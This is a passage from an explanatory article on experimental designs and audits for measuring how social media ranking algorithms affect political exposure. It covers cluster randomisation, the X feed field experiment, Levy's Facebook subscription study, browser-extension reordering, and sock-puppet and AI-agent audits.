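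### Randomising whole groups of friends

Interference shrinks if friends get the same feed. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) proposes doing this by randomising clusters of users instead of individuals. The platform divides the follow graph into clusters with many ties inside and few between them, then randomly chooses which clusters get the new ranking. If Nadia's cluster gets it, so do most of the people whose reshares reach her.

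The table applies this to the two-group model, with half the population on the new ranking. Contacts outside a person's cluster are split evenly between the two rankings.

| What the platform randomises | Measured loss of views, 50% same-side contacts | Measured loss of views, 80% same-side contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | 10% | 10% |
| Clusters containing 80% of each person's contacts | 19% | 33% |
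| Clusters containing all of each person's contacts | 25% | 78% |

The bottom row gives the true effect of launching the new ranking for everyone. Randomising by clusters that contain 80% of contacts recovers most of that effect in the mixed network but less than half in the homophilous one, where long cascades have more chances to cross between clusters. Contacts also cross between real clusters, so cluster results are better read as an improved estimate than as the full effect.

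Facebook had run many such experiments by 2020. Karrer and colleagues describe a system that can divide the friendship graph into new clusters every week and that, by default, runs a cluster-randomised test beside an ordinary one. If the two results differ, as 33% and 10% do here, interference is present, and the gap gives some idea of its size. They also found that clusters of very unequal sizes often captured interference better than equal ones without making the estimates less accurate.

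LinkedIn has used a smaller unit, the ego cluster, made up of one person and their immediate contacts. The platform changes the contacts' feeds and measures what happens to the person in the middle. The clusters must not overlap, which limits how many a platform can form. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that a later method increased the number of usable clusters fivefold.

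All these designs cost precision, because members of a cluster resemble one another and each extra member adds little new information. With n users per cluster and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

For clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 51, so a million users assigned in clusters give roughly the same precision as 20,000 assigned individually. Homophily makes this correlation especially large for political exposure, because people whose friends share their politics tend to see the same party's posts. *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) also finds that such similarity between neighbours is an important source of variance in these estimates.

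Whether cluster experiments reduce bias enough to justify their higher variance depends on how much people influence one another. Statisticians often judge an estimate by its mean squared error, which is its bias squared plus its variance. Suppose a ranking truly reduces views by 12%. Estimates from an ordinary experiment average 10% with a standard error of half a point, and those from a cluster experiment average 11% with a standard error of five points. The mean squared errors are 2² + 0.5² = 4.25 and 1² + 5² = 26, so the ordinary experiment is better despite its larger bias. If the true reduction is 78% and the ordinary estimate still averages 10%, its bias is 68 points and the cluster experiment is much better. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) similarly concludes that clusters help most when social influence is strong and people's contacts tend to know one another.

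### Politically lopsided clusters

If homophily keeps most friendships within a political side, a program can more easily find clusters with few outside ties, and little will leak between them. But those clusters will differ in their politics.

Suppose a platform has ten equally large clusters of users, five of them 80% left-leaning and five 20% left-leaning, and draws five at random for the new ranking. In about one draw in five, at least four of the five clusters come from the same side. With four left-leaning clusters and one right-leaning one, the test group is 68% left-leaning and the control group 32%. A left-wing party's posts will then reach far more people in the test group even if the new ranking changes nothing.

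Chance imbalances between the groups average out over many repetitions, so the design is unbiased. However, a platform usually runs an experiment only once. A large imbalance is unlikely with thousands of clusters, but its likelihood depends on the number of clusters, which is always far smaller than the number of users.

*Optimal Design under Interference, Homophily, and Robustness Trade-offs* (Thiyageswaran, Kokot and colleagues, 2026) shows that homophily can make the total error of a cluster-randomised experiment larger than that of a simpler design. Interference is a reason to give friends the same condition, while homophily is a reason to spread each condition across different social groups. The paper's method chooses the assignment that best balances the two, while keeping enough randomness to guard against differences that the network does not reveal. In tests on simulated networks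 and on data from villages in Karnataka, India, where ties follow caste, the method had a smaller worst-case error than assigning either individuals or clusters across a wide range of conditions.

A platform that knows its clusters' politics can also pair similar clusters and randomise within each pair. In the example with ten clusters, pairing would rule out a split of four to one. Adjusting for each cluster's past exposure to the party's posts would reduce the noise further. Karrer and colleagues report that this kind of adjustment substantially improved precision at Facebook.

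The Meta election experiments did none of this. Consent is one obstacle. The 23,000 volunteers were scattered across the United States and didn't form clusters, and the researchers could not change their friends' feeds without asking the friends too. A platform testing its own product, as Twitter did with its holdback, faces fewer such limits.

### Randomising authors instead of readers

The platform can also randomly select authors and apply a new ranking rule to their posts in everyone's feed. When Nadia's friend reshares such a post, the rule applies to it in Nadia's feed, in her friends' feeds and at every later step, so the experiment captures whole cascades. In the two-group model with 80% same-side contacts, it would measure the full loss of 78% without the platform having to form clusters.

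In this design, boosted posts displace others because a feed has a limited number of places. Suppose Nadia scrolls through 60 posts a day, and a boost for half of all authors gives them 36 places and leaves 24 for the rest. Comparing the two groups suggests that the boost gives authors 50% more places, but if every author got it, each half would have 30 places, as before. Testing the boost on a small share of authors reduces this displacement, but it doesn't show what happens when everyone gets the boost.

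The estimates are also less precise, because a country may have only a few hundred legislators and a handful of famous ones receive much of the attention. The total reach of the group that includes the prime minister may depend more on that one account than on the ranking rule. Researchers can improve precision by comparing each author's reach with their own earlier reach, and by switching the rule on and off for the same authors in random weeks.

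A platform can use an author lottery to test a penalty, a boost or a ban on recommendations, because such a rule can apply to one author's posts and not another's. It cannot use one to test a chronological feed, because the order of a feed involves all the posts in it. To compare ranked and chronological feeds across a whole platform, it would still have to randomise readers, in clusters large enough that most resharing happens within them.

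## Experiments on recruited users without the platform's help

Researchers can run experiments on a feed without asking the platform. They can't change the ranking for everyone, but they can recruit volunteers and pay them to use a particular feed setting, ask them to follow particular accounts, or have them install a browser extension, a small program that can record a web page and rearrange it before it appears on the screen. If the researchers assign these changes at random, the groups will be about equally homophilous, as in a platform's own experiments.

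| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Feed setting | The accounts each person follows at the start | Ranking and recommendations together and, after some weeks, any new follows they cause |
| Accounts followed | The platform's ranking system | How much of a followed account's content the feed shows |
| Order of posts | The accounts followed and most of the platform's selection | The effect of moving one kind of post |

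An extension also records the posts that appeared, which public engagement counts don't show. The main drawbacks are small samples and limited coverage. These extensions run on desktop browsers, so they miss what people see on their phones.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between "For you", its algorithmic feed, and "Following", a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice and ran without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and promised $2.50 for staying on it and answering a final survey. The 4,965 people who finished spent an average of seven weeks in the study between July and September 2023.

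Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The design therefore contains two experiments, one for each starting feed. The first covers the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and compares those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. The second covers the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed and compares those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed.

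Volunteers can ignore their instructions. In the final survey, 85.38% said they had kept to the assigned setting always or most of the time. The researchers checked the setting of those who ran their browser extension, and 89.15% were on the right one. People who switch to the other feed make the two groups more alike, so the measured effects are probably a little too small. Gauthier and colleagues got very similar estimates when they used the self-reports to correct for this.

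### Two feeds for the same user

The extension saved the first 100 posts that each setting would show. 784 people ran it at the start and 599 at the end. A language model then labelled the posts and the accounts that posted them.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
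| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Both columns describe the same users with the same follow graphs, so homophily can't explain the differences between them. The algorithm increased the share of conservative posts by about 20% and the share of liberal posts by about 3%, relative to the chronological feed. Liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, probably because Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the sample by more than two to one.

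The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats, whose feeds became more mixed, and for Republicans and independents. Among Democrats, that share rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one. Among Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. Posts by activists were an exception, since the algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side in both groups.

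This comparison combines the effects of reordering and recommendation, and it describes a ranking that X has since replaced.

### How the algorithm changed whom people followed

Someone who switches to the algorithmic feed sees posts from strangers and may start following some of them. After the final survey, Gauthier and colleagues collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts, by 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.31), than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The difference was similar for conservative political activists, but not significant for liberal accounts. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

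To measure how these new follows changed exposure, the researchers compared only chronological feeds, which the extension could capture whichever setting a participant had been using. Suppose Nadia joined the study from the chronological feed and spent seven weeks on the algorithmic one, while Omar, a similar user, stayed on the chronological feed. At the end, the extension records both of their chronological feeds. X's algorithm doesn't rank either feed, so if Nadia's contains more conservative posts, that day's ranking can't be the reason. Across many randomly assigned users like them, the difference between the two groups has to come from the accounts they followed or unfollowed during the study.

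The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). Gauthier and colleagues report this as a 60% increase, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 24%. The groups showed no such difference in a placebo test on feeds from before the experiment.

The article also reports that the share of posts from conservative political activists rose by 6.1 points, or 28%. These figures imply a starting share of about 22%, which is close to the table's figure for all political activists and far above its figure for conservative ones (8.4%). The label "conservative" may therefore be wrong, but this doesn't affect the 9.0-point result.

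One possible reason for a difference as large as nine points, after only a modest change in whom people follow, is that a chronological feed favours accounts that post often. If Nadia follows 200 accounts that each post once a day and adds five activists who each post 20 times a day, the activists make up 2% of the accounts she follows but a third of the posts in her feed.

### Why part of the follow graph is an effect of the algorithm

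The study roughly estimates both factors in the long-run comparison between two rankings, X's algorithm (r) and the chronological feed (r′). The follow graphs that grow under each are g(r) and g(r′). The table uses shares of posts instead of total impressions.

| Factor | What the study compares | Conservative share of posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-run effect, same graph | The same user's two feeds | 17.1% against 14.6% | about 1.2 |
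| Effect of the graph's history, same ranking | Chronological feeds after seven weeks on different settings | about 24% against 15% | about 1.6 |

Among people who had switched the algorithm on, some of the conservative posts in the chronological baseline came from accounts the algorithm had introduced them to. They followed those accounts voluntarily, but the follows were also an effect of the ranking, since people who stayed on the chronological feed made fewer of them. A researcher who used only that baseline would find the ratio of 1.2 and credit everything else, including these follows, to users' own choices.

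The ratio of 1.6 is much less certain than the 1.2. Its confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.0, so the study doesn't show that the algorithm's effect through following is larger than its direct effect. If a quarter of the 599 people who ran the extension at the end had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the estimate comes from about 150 people. They had also deliberately avoided the algorithm, and typical users may react differently. The two ratios come from different groups, so multiplying them would give only a rough estimate of the total effect.

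The result also does not show that the algorithm increased homophily. Following another conservative activist makes the network more homophilous if the follower is a Republican and less so if the follower is a Democrat. Gauthier and colleagues report the effect on following for all participants together, which establishes a shift to the right but not stronger sorting by party.

### Opinions changed in one direction only

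Switching the algorithm on moved people's political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and gave higher priority to issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. An index of all the questions about policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change.

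For people who switched the algorithm off, the same index changed by 0.017 standard deviations, if anything in the conservative direction. The reported precision implies a margin of error of about ±0.045. A full reversal would have been a change of −0.12, so the lack of an effect isn't just due to too few participants. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party compared with feelings towards one's own.

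Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because people who have used the algorithm for years already follow accounts it introduced to them, and they keep seeing those accounts' posts after switching to a chronological feed. If so, Meta's 2020 experiment, which took the algorithm away from people who were used to it, could have found no effect on attitudes even if the algorithm had influenced those attitudes earlier.

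The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because it didn't randomise whom people followed. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were also older than the rest, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics left the results much the same, but it can't remove differences in unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control over what one reads. A cleaner test would randomly assign new users to one setting or the other from their first day, before they had any history with the algorithm.

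### Randomising subscriptions on Facebook

A researcher can also do the reverse, changing whom people follow and observing how the algorithm ranks the resulting posts. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, did this on Facebook. In February and March 2018, he used Facebook advertisements to recruit 37,494 American adults for a survey. Near the end of the survey, a random third saw buttons for subscribing to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and *The New York Times*. Another third saw buttons for four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*, and the rest saw none. Participants who already subscribed to one of the outlets saw a substitute instead.

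Participants could decline the offer, and nobody was paid to accept it. Levy reports that 59% of people subscribed to at least one outlet when the outlets offered matched their politics, and 48% did when the outlets were from the other side. Facebook's ranking then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw. A browser extension recorded the feeds of a smaller group, including 1,059 people who had been offered either like-minded or opposing outlets.

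People in this smaller group saw far more posts from the outlets they had been offered if those outlets were like-minded. To find out why, Levy wrote exposure as a product,

E = S × A × U,

where S is the number of offered outlets a person subscribed to, A is the share of the feed that each subscription supplies, and U is the total number of posts the person saw. The ranking mainly affects A. The figures below are invented.

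| | Opposing outlets | Like-minded outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, S | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share of the feed per subscription, A | 1% | 2% |
| All posts seen, U | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Posts seen from the offered outlets, E | 10 | 33 |

The gap is 23 posts. Starting from the opposing outlets' values, raising only S to 1.5 adds 5 posts, raising only A to 2% adds 10, and raising only U to 1,100 adds 1. The other 7 appear only when at least two of these numbers rise together, because the three are multiplied together.

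In the real data, the algorithm was the largest component, at about 40% of the gap. The rest came from people accepting fewer offers of opposing outlets, using Facebook less after receiving one, and combinations of the three. The drop in Facebook use was only weakly significant. If it is real, it gives a platform a commercial reason to show people less content from the other side.

*The Facebook filter bubble* (2021), a summary by the American Economic Association, gives an example. A liberal who subscribes to MSNBC sees more posts from MSNBC than a liberal who subscribes to Fox News sees from Fox News. Each person subscribes to the outlet being compared, so a lack of subscription can't explain the difference.

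### What the 40% includes

The 40% is a share of the gap in posts from newly offered outlets, so it doesn't mean that Facebook's algorithm caused 40% of the political lean in people's feeds. An important weakness of the design is that chance decided who received an offer but not who accepted it. A liberal who agrees to subscribe to Fox News probably differs from one who agrees to subscribe to MSNBC, and may use Facebook differently.

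Outlets also publish at different rates, which affects A even without any filtering. This effect partly cancels out because each outlet is like-minded for some participants and opposing for others, but some of it remains because the sample has more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Levy tried several other versions of the calculation, and most gave similar, though often imprecise, results.

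A also reflects what users do, such as skipping an outlet's posts. Levy found that the algorithm's part of the gap grew slightly over time, which suggests the ranking was learning from such behaviour. He cautions that Facebook need not have ranked posts by whether they matched a user's beliefs. He also found no sign that Facebook selected among an outlet's articles to match users' politics, for example by showing conservatives a newspaper's more conservative articles.

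By contrast, in the control group, which received no offers, the posts in people's feeds were no more like-minded than the outlets they subscribed to. Levy's explanation is that people who subscribe to an opposing outlet without prompting are unusually interested in it, so the ranking is less likely to hold back its posts. The control group is therefore the better guide to ordinary feeds in 2018, and it suggests that Facebook's ranking added little to their lean. If someone persuaded users to follow the other side, much of the new material would probably not reach them, since their situation would be closer to that of the people who received offers.

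The subscriptions still affected which news sites people visited. In the two weeks after the survey, people offered conservative outlets visited more conservative news sites than people offered liberal ones, and the difference in slant was 14% of the usual gap between conservatives and liberals. Facebook's ranking system had not changed, so this is direct evidence of how much a few changes to the follow graph can affect the news people read. Two months later, people offered opposing outlets were slightly less hostile to the other party than those offered like-minded ones, by 0.03 standard deviations, but the outlets' slant had no detectable effect on political opinions.

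### What people say they want to see

Following an account doesn't indicate which of its posts a user wants to read. Nadia may follow a commentator for his posts about housing but not want to read his quarrels. If the ranking shows her the quarrels, comparing her feed with a chronological baseline shows that the ranking picked them more often than chance, but not whether she would have picked them herself.

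For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that the ranked feed would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets mixed together and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it. The researchers randomized only the order of the tweets in the survey. Each user served as their own comparison, so there were no treatment and control groups.

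Tweets in the ranked feed were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan than those in the chronological feed, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents by the same amount. Political tweets in the ranked feed also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Participants liked the ranked feed very slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (−0.18). Their preferences therefore can't fully explain which political tweets the ranking selected.

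The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person rated highest out of roughly twenty. This feed was less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranked one, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side was about the same in both. A ranking that followed people's stated preferences more closely might therefore have made their feeds more one-sided.

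That conclusion is tentative because Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of the tweets in the pool. The pool may have contained few polite posts from the other side, which people might have welcomed. The study also compares the two feeds at a single moment, and the researchers acknowledge that Twitter's ranking had already influenced whom participants followed. Gauthier and colleagues later measured that effect on X.

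### Which accounts gained on Twitter

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* uses the same feeds to examine why right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the ranking than others. The researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones to balance the sample, then counted how many people saw each account in each type of feed. Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. The Associated Press appeared in 40 fewer ranked feeds than chronological ones, and *The New York Times* in 33 fewer. Gauthier and colleagues found the same loss of visibility for news organisations on X that summer.

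The accounts people followed don't explain the pattern. Among Democrats, right-leaning accounts appeared in ranked feeds about twice as often as their share of followed accounts would predict. Among Republicans, they appeared about 13% more often than predicted. Left-leaning accounts appeared less often than predicted in both groups.

The advantage of right-leaning accounts over neutral ones disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, especially how often an account posted content that stirred up conflict and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account since buying Twitter. Left-leaning accounts were still at a disadvantage. The researchers conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of their behavior and Musk's attention rather than their politics.

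The adjustment helps explain how the ranking worked, but it doesn't show that the results were politically balanced. Musk interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts in the analysis, about twice the 48 expected if he had ignored politics. If his attention increased their reach, it was one of the ways the right gained, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect in question. Musk may also have noticed accounts because the ranking was already promoting them. The researchers say that their findings are not necessarily causal.

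They also found that the chronological feed was more sorted by party than the ranked one. They linked participants who had seen the same account and measured how far the links joined people on the same side. The chronological feed scored 0.15 and the ranked feed 0.06, where 0 means no sorting. This fits with homophily coming mainly from people's own follows, but a few famous accounts could produce much of the difference. The 179 people who saw Musk in their ranked feeds were all linked to one another through him, even if their feeds had little else in common. Those links make up nearly a quarter of all possible pairs.

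### Reordering posts in the browser

A browser extension can change just one thing about a feed, whereas switching between feed settings changes many at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used an extension to move hostile political posts within X's "For you" feed. The extension intercepted the feed as it loaded and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Before the intervention, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

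The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, took part in the summer of 2024. After three days with their normal feeds, they spent a week in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The researchers took these added posts from other participants' feeds because they couldn't see X's full inventory. The second experiment therefore changed which posts were available as well as their order.

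Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them can have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

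The accounts people followed, X's recommendations and the order of most other posts stayed the same, so the difference in feelings can be traced to hostile posts much more directly than in a comparison with a chronological feed. But the experiment doesn't measure how much X's ranking promotes such posts, because it compares X's feed with one that the researchers designed. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on affective polarisation where Gauthier and colleagues found none. This may be because removing nine in ten hostile posts is likely to change how many of them people see far more than switching feed settings does.

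Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people reshared posts, and they expect any true effect to be small, but their figures are also compatible with a large one. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they viewed, against 0.74% in the control group, and people who saw more reshared 1.07%, against 0.52% in their control group. If differences of that size are real, they would matter a great deal for a cascade in a homophilous network, where a small change in the reshare rate can multiply a post's reach. The experiment couldn't capture the later steps of a cascade because the participants' followers had ordinary feeds.

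The same tool could separate the effects of recommendation and reordering by deleting the recommended posts from an algorithmic feed and leaving the rest in the platform's order. But an extension can only work with what the platform sends to the browser, so it can't restore a followed account's post that the ranking has left out.

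## Audits with test accounts and published code

In a test-account audit, often called a sock-puppet audit, researchers register accounts, choose whom each one follows, and run a program that logs in on a schedule and records the ranked and chronological feeds. The program follows the same rules of behaviour for every account. Because a test account starts with no friends, researchers can choose its whole network. They can't do this with real people, although Levy could offer them a few new subscriptions.

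A researcher using test accounts can control homophily by choosing whom each account follows. If one account follows a left-leaning list and another a right-leaning list, the researcher can compare the chronological and algorithmic feeds for each. A difference between one account's two feeds comes from the platform's selection, and a difference between the two accounts' chronological feeds comes from whom they follow.

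### Follow networks in the 2022 US midterms

In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) applied this design to Twitter in November 2022. They built networks for 20 accounts as in their "Who to Follow" audit, adding accounts from Twitter's suggestions or from contacts' retweets. Twitter's restrictions left incomplete data for two accounts. Of the other 18, five had left-leaning networks, five had right-leaning ones and eight were near the middle. The researchers logged in to each account twice a day for 24 days and recorded the first 50 tweets in each feed, without liking or posting anything.

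The researchers scored authors from −1, for those who mainly retweeted influential left-leaning accounts, to 1, for those who mainly retweeted influential right-leaning accounts. Having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one raised the average author's score by 1.54. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed raised it by 0.12, so the network's effect was about 13 times as large.

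That 13-to-1 ratio compares the effect of the ranking with the effect of replacing one side's entire network with the other's. The accounts that the two groups followed had average scores of −0.65 and 0.72, a gap of 1.37. At that rate, someone with 200 follows would get a shift of 0.12 by replacing about 11 left-leaning accounts with right-leaning ones. Few people replace their whole network this way, so the ranking matters more in practice than the ratio suggests.

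The ranking may have shifted left-leaning accounts' feeds rightwards without favouring the right. It showed these accounts less election content than the chronological feed did (24.9% of posts, against 30.5%), and authors who don't post about politics score zero, which pulls a left-leaning average rightwards. Their chronological feeds were also further left than the accounts they followed, and their ranked feeds did not differ significantly from their follow lists. Neutral and right-leaning accounts, however, had ranked feeds to the right of their follow lists.

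The researchers also counted the sessions in which an account saw at least one tweet about a false, misleading or unsupported election rumour.

| Network | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Neutral | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| Right-leaning | 14.2% | 28.3% |

Only the increase for accounts with right-leaning networks was statistically significant. Rumours appeared in their chronological feeds almost six times as often as in those of left-leaning accounts, and the ranking doubled that rate. The doubling was from 34 sessions to 68, all from five accounts, so one or two unusual follow lists could have produced much of it.

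Twitter's ranked feed contained far fewer links of any kind than the chronological feed, so a simple count of links to unreliable websites would make the ranking look like a filter against bad sources. Right-leaning accounts saw at least one such link in 92.5% of chronological sessions but only 27.1% of ranked ones. Yet about 30% of the links these accounts saw were unreliable in both feeds.

### What X shows a new account

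In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) used 120 accounts on X. Thirty followed nobody and so had no network. They divided the other 90 into left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced groups, which followed short lists of news outlets and politicians. From October 2 to November 19, 2024, they collected 9.79 million tweets from the accounts' "For you" feeds without interacting with any of them.

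Among the 20 authors that X showed most to the accounts that followed no one, right-leaning authors supplied 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. Homophily can't explain this gap, since these accounts had no friends or subscriptions, but popularity could. If X shows new accounts whatever is getting the most engagement, and right-leaning authors were getting more that autumn, new users would see this skew even without a rule that favours the right. Testing that would require a baseline of the most popular political posts on the platform.

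Following a few accounts was enough to override the default. Balanced accounts received a roughly even mix of left-leaning and right-leaning recommendations, and partisan accounts received mostly recommendations that matched their own side.

Ye and colleagues also report amplification for the partisan accounts, but with the balanced accounts' feeds as the baseline. For a left-leaning account, the amplification of an author is

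(E in left-leaning accounts' feeds + 1) ÷ (E in balanced accounts' feeds + 1) − 1,

where E is the author's appearances per 1,000 tweets, with more weight for places near the top. The most amplified partisan authors gained more than 50%. Both feeds come from the same ranking, so this ratio measures the effect of changing the follow list, V(r, g) against V(r, g′). It shows how homophily enters recommendations. Someone who follows a few Democrats receives posts from Democratic strangers, and a count that credits every stranger's post to the algorithm would miss the part that her own choices played.

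### AI agents as test users

A feed algorithm can't personalize much for a test account that never reacts to posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the language model GPT-4o operated accounts on X from November 5 to 28, 2024. The model's instructions for each account described one of 14 personas, with an age, gender, home town, education and political type from a Pew Research Center survey. The model first chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. It then read posts one at a time and decided whether to like each one, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. Each account was scheduled to browse both of X's feeds four times a day. The researchers planned 1,120 accounts, but only 826 got through registration.

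The amplification ratio here compares the share of each kind of post in the same accounts' two feeds.

| Kind of post | Chronological share | Amplification, all agents | Left-leaning agents | Right-leaning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
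| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

Right-leaning posts gained about as much visibility among left-leaning agents as among right-leaning agents, which Morosini and colleagues interpret as a general boost for such posts. If the ranking had simply given each side more of what it agreed with, these posts would have become less visible to left-leaning agents. The overall gain is close to the roughly 20% that Gauthier and colleagues measured for conservative posts in real users' feeds in 2023.

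The agents' habits may have contributed. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, far more than most people would, and X may treat that as a sign of interest. If an agent playing a Democrat keeps opening the replies under hostile right-wing posts, X could be showing it more of them as a result.

The agents followed a new author only 13 times in 243,259 decisions, so the results describe a short-run effect on a nearly fixed network. However, that network began with accounts X suggested. Right-leaning posts were already more than twice as common as left-leaning ones in the chronological feeds, possibly because of those suggestions or the mix of personas.

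The design can also separate the effects of a user's apparent identity from those of their behaviour. Some accounts shared a persona but differed in declared age, the gender suggested by their name or the state of their internet address. On average, these signals had no clear effect on political exposure. Their effects seemed to vary between personas, but the team treats that result as exploratory because each combination had at most 20 accounts.

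### Separating reordering from insertion

Morosini and colleagues caution that X's two feeds draw on different pools of posts as well as ordering them differently, so their ratio combines both effects. An auditor can separate the two by counting in-network posts on their own, which is easy when the follow list is known. Let c be the right-leaning share of the chronological feed. In the ranked feed, let a be the right-leaning share of in-network posts, b the right-leaning share of out-of-network posts, and q the fraction of posts that are out-of-network. Then

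right-leaning share of the ranked feed − c = (a − c) + q(b − a).

The term a − c is the effect of reordering, and q(b − a) is the effect of inserting strangers' posts. With invented values of c = 20%, a = 22%, b = 32% and q = 0.5, the ranked feed is 27% right-leaning, seven percentage points above c. Reordering accounts for two of those points and insertion for five. In Ye and colleagues' audit, q was between 0.56 and 0.62 for accounts that followed anyone, so insertion could have had a large effect.

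Percentages can hide a loss of impressions. In 100 posts from the chronological feed, 20 are right-leaning, all from followed accounts. In 100 posts from the ranked feed, 50 come from followed accounts, and 11 of those (22%) are right-leaning. The right-leaning accounts a user follows therefore lose nearly half their impressions in her feed, even though right-leaning content gains overall. The followed accounts' posts in the ranked feed also only approximate a feed without recommendations, because the platform would have to fill the empty places with lower-ranked posts from followed accounts.

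### How the choice of accounts affects an audit

Outsiders can't check an audit of a real platform against the truth, because they don't know the ranking rule. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, therefore simulated a platform with a rule they chose. They took 6,363 real Twitter accounts from a database of French political discussion, together with tweets from many of the accounts they followed. They trained a model on feeds donated by volunteers and used it to rank the tweets by how likely each user was to like or retweet them.

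Measured across all users, this ranking could appear to amplify the mainstream right more than the mainstream left, as Huszár and colleagues had found on Twitter. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti separated users by political leaning, the ranking favoured posts that matched each user's politics.

A rule that treats every party alike can produce such a gap. Suppose a ranking raises every party's reach by 50% among its own supporters and cuts it by 20% among everyone else.

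| | People reached in chronological feeds | People reached in ranked feeds | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing party | 90 supporters + 10 others | 135 + 8 = 143 | +43% |
| Left-wing party | 60 supporters + 40 others | 90 + 32 = 122 | +22% |

The right-wing party gains more only because its audience was more one-sided to begin with. This could also explain the 2020 Twitter result. It fits the AI-agent audit less well, because right-leaning posts gained there among left-leaning agents too.

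Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also varied how many accounts each user follows and how far the user scrolls, and they conclude that auditors need realistic values for both. Two earlier audits of Twitter used eight accounts each, and in one of them the accounts followed fewer than 60 others. When an account follows few others, its ranked and chronological feeds can overlap heavily however the algorithm orders posts. For example, if the followed accounts supply 60 posts and the program records 50 from each feed, a ranked feed without recommendations must share at least 40 posts with the chronological feed, whereas with 1,000 posts available the two might share none.

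Collecting many tweets doesn't make up for using few accounts, because accounts with similar follow lists see many of the same posts. Follow lists made up of politicians and news outlets also leave out friends and family. A test account that never reshares has no effect on real friends' feeds, so an audit cannot measure how a different ranking would change a cascade. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, notes that results from simulated users may be hard to reproduce and may soon be out of date.

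### Copying a real viewer on YouTube

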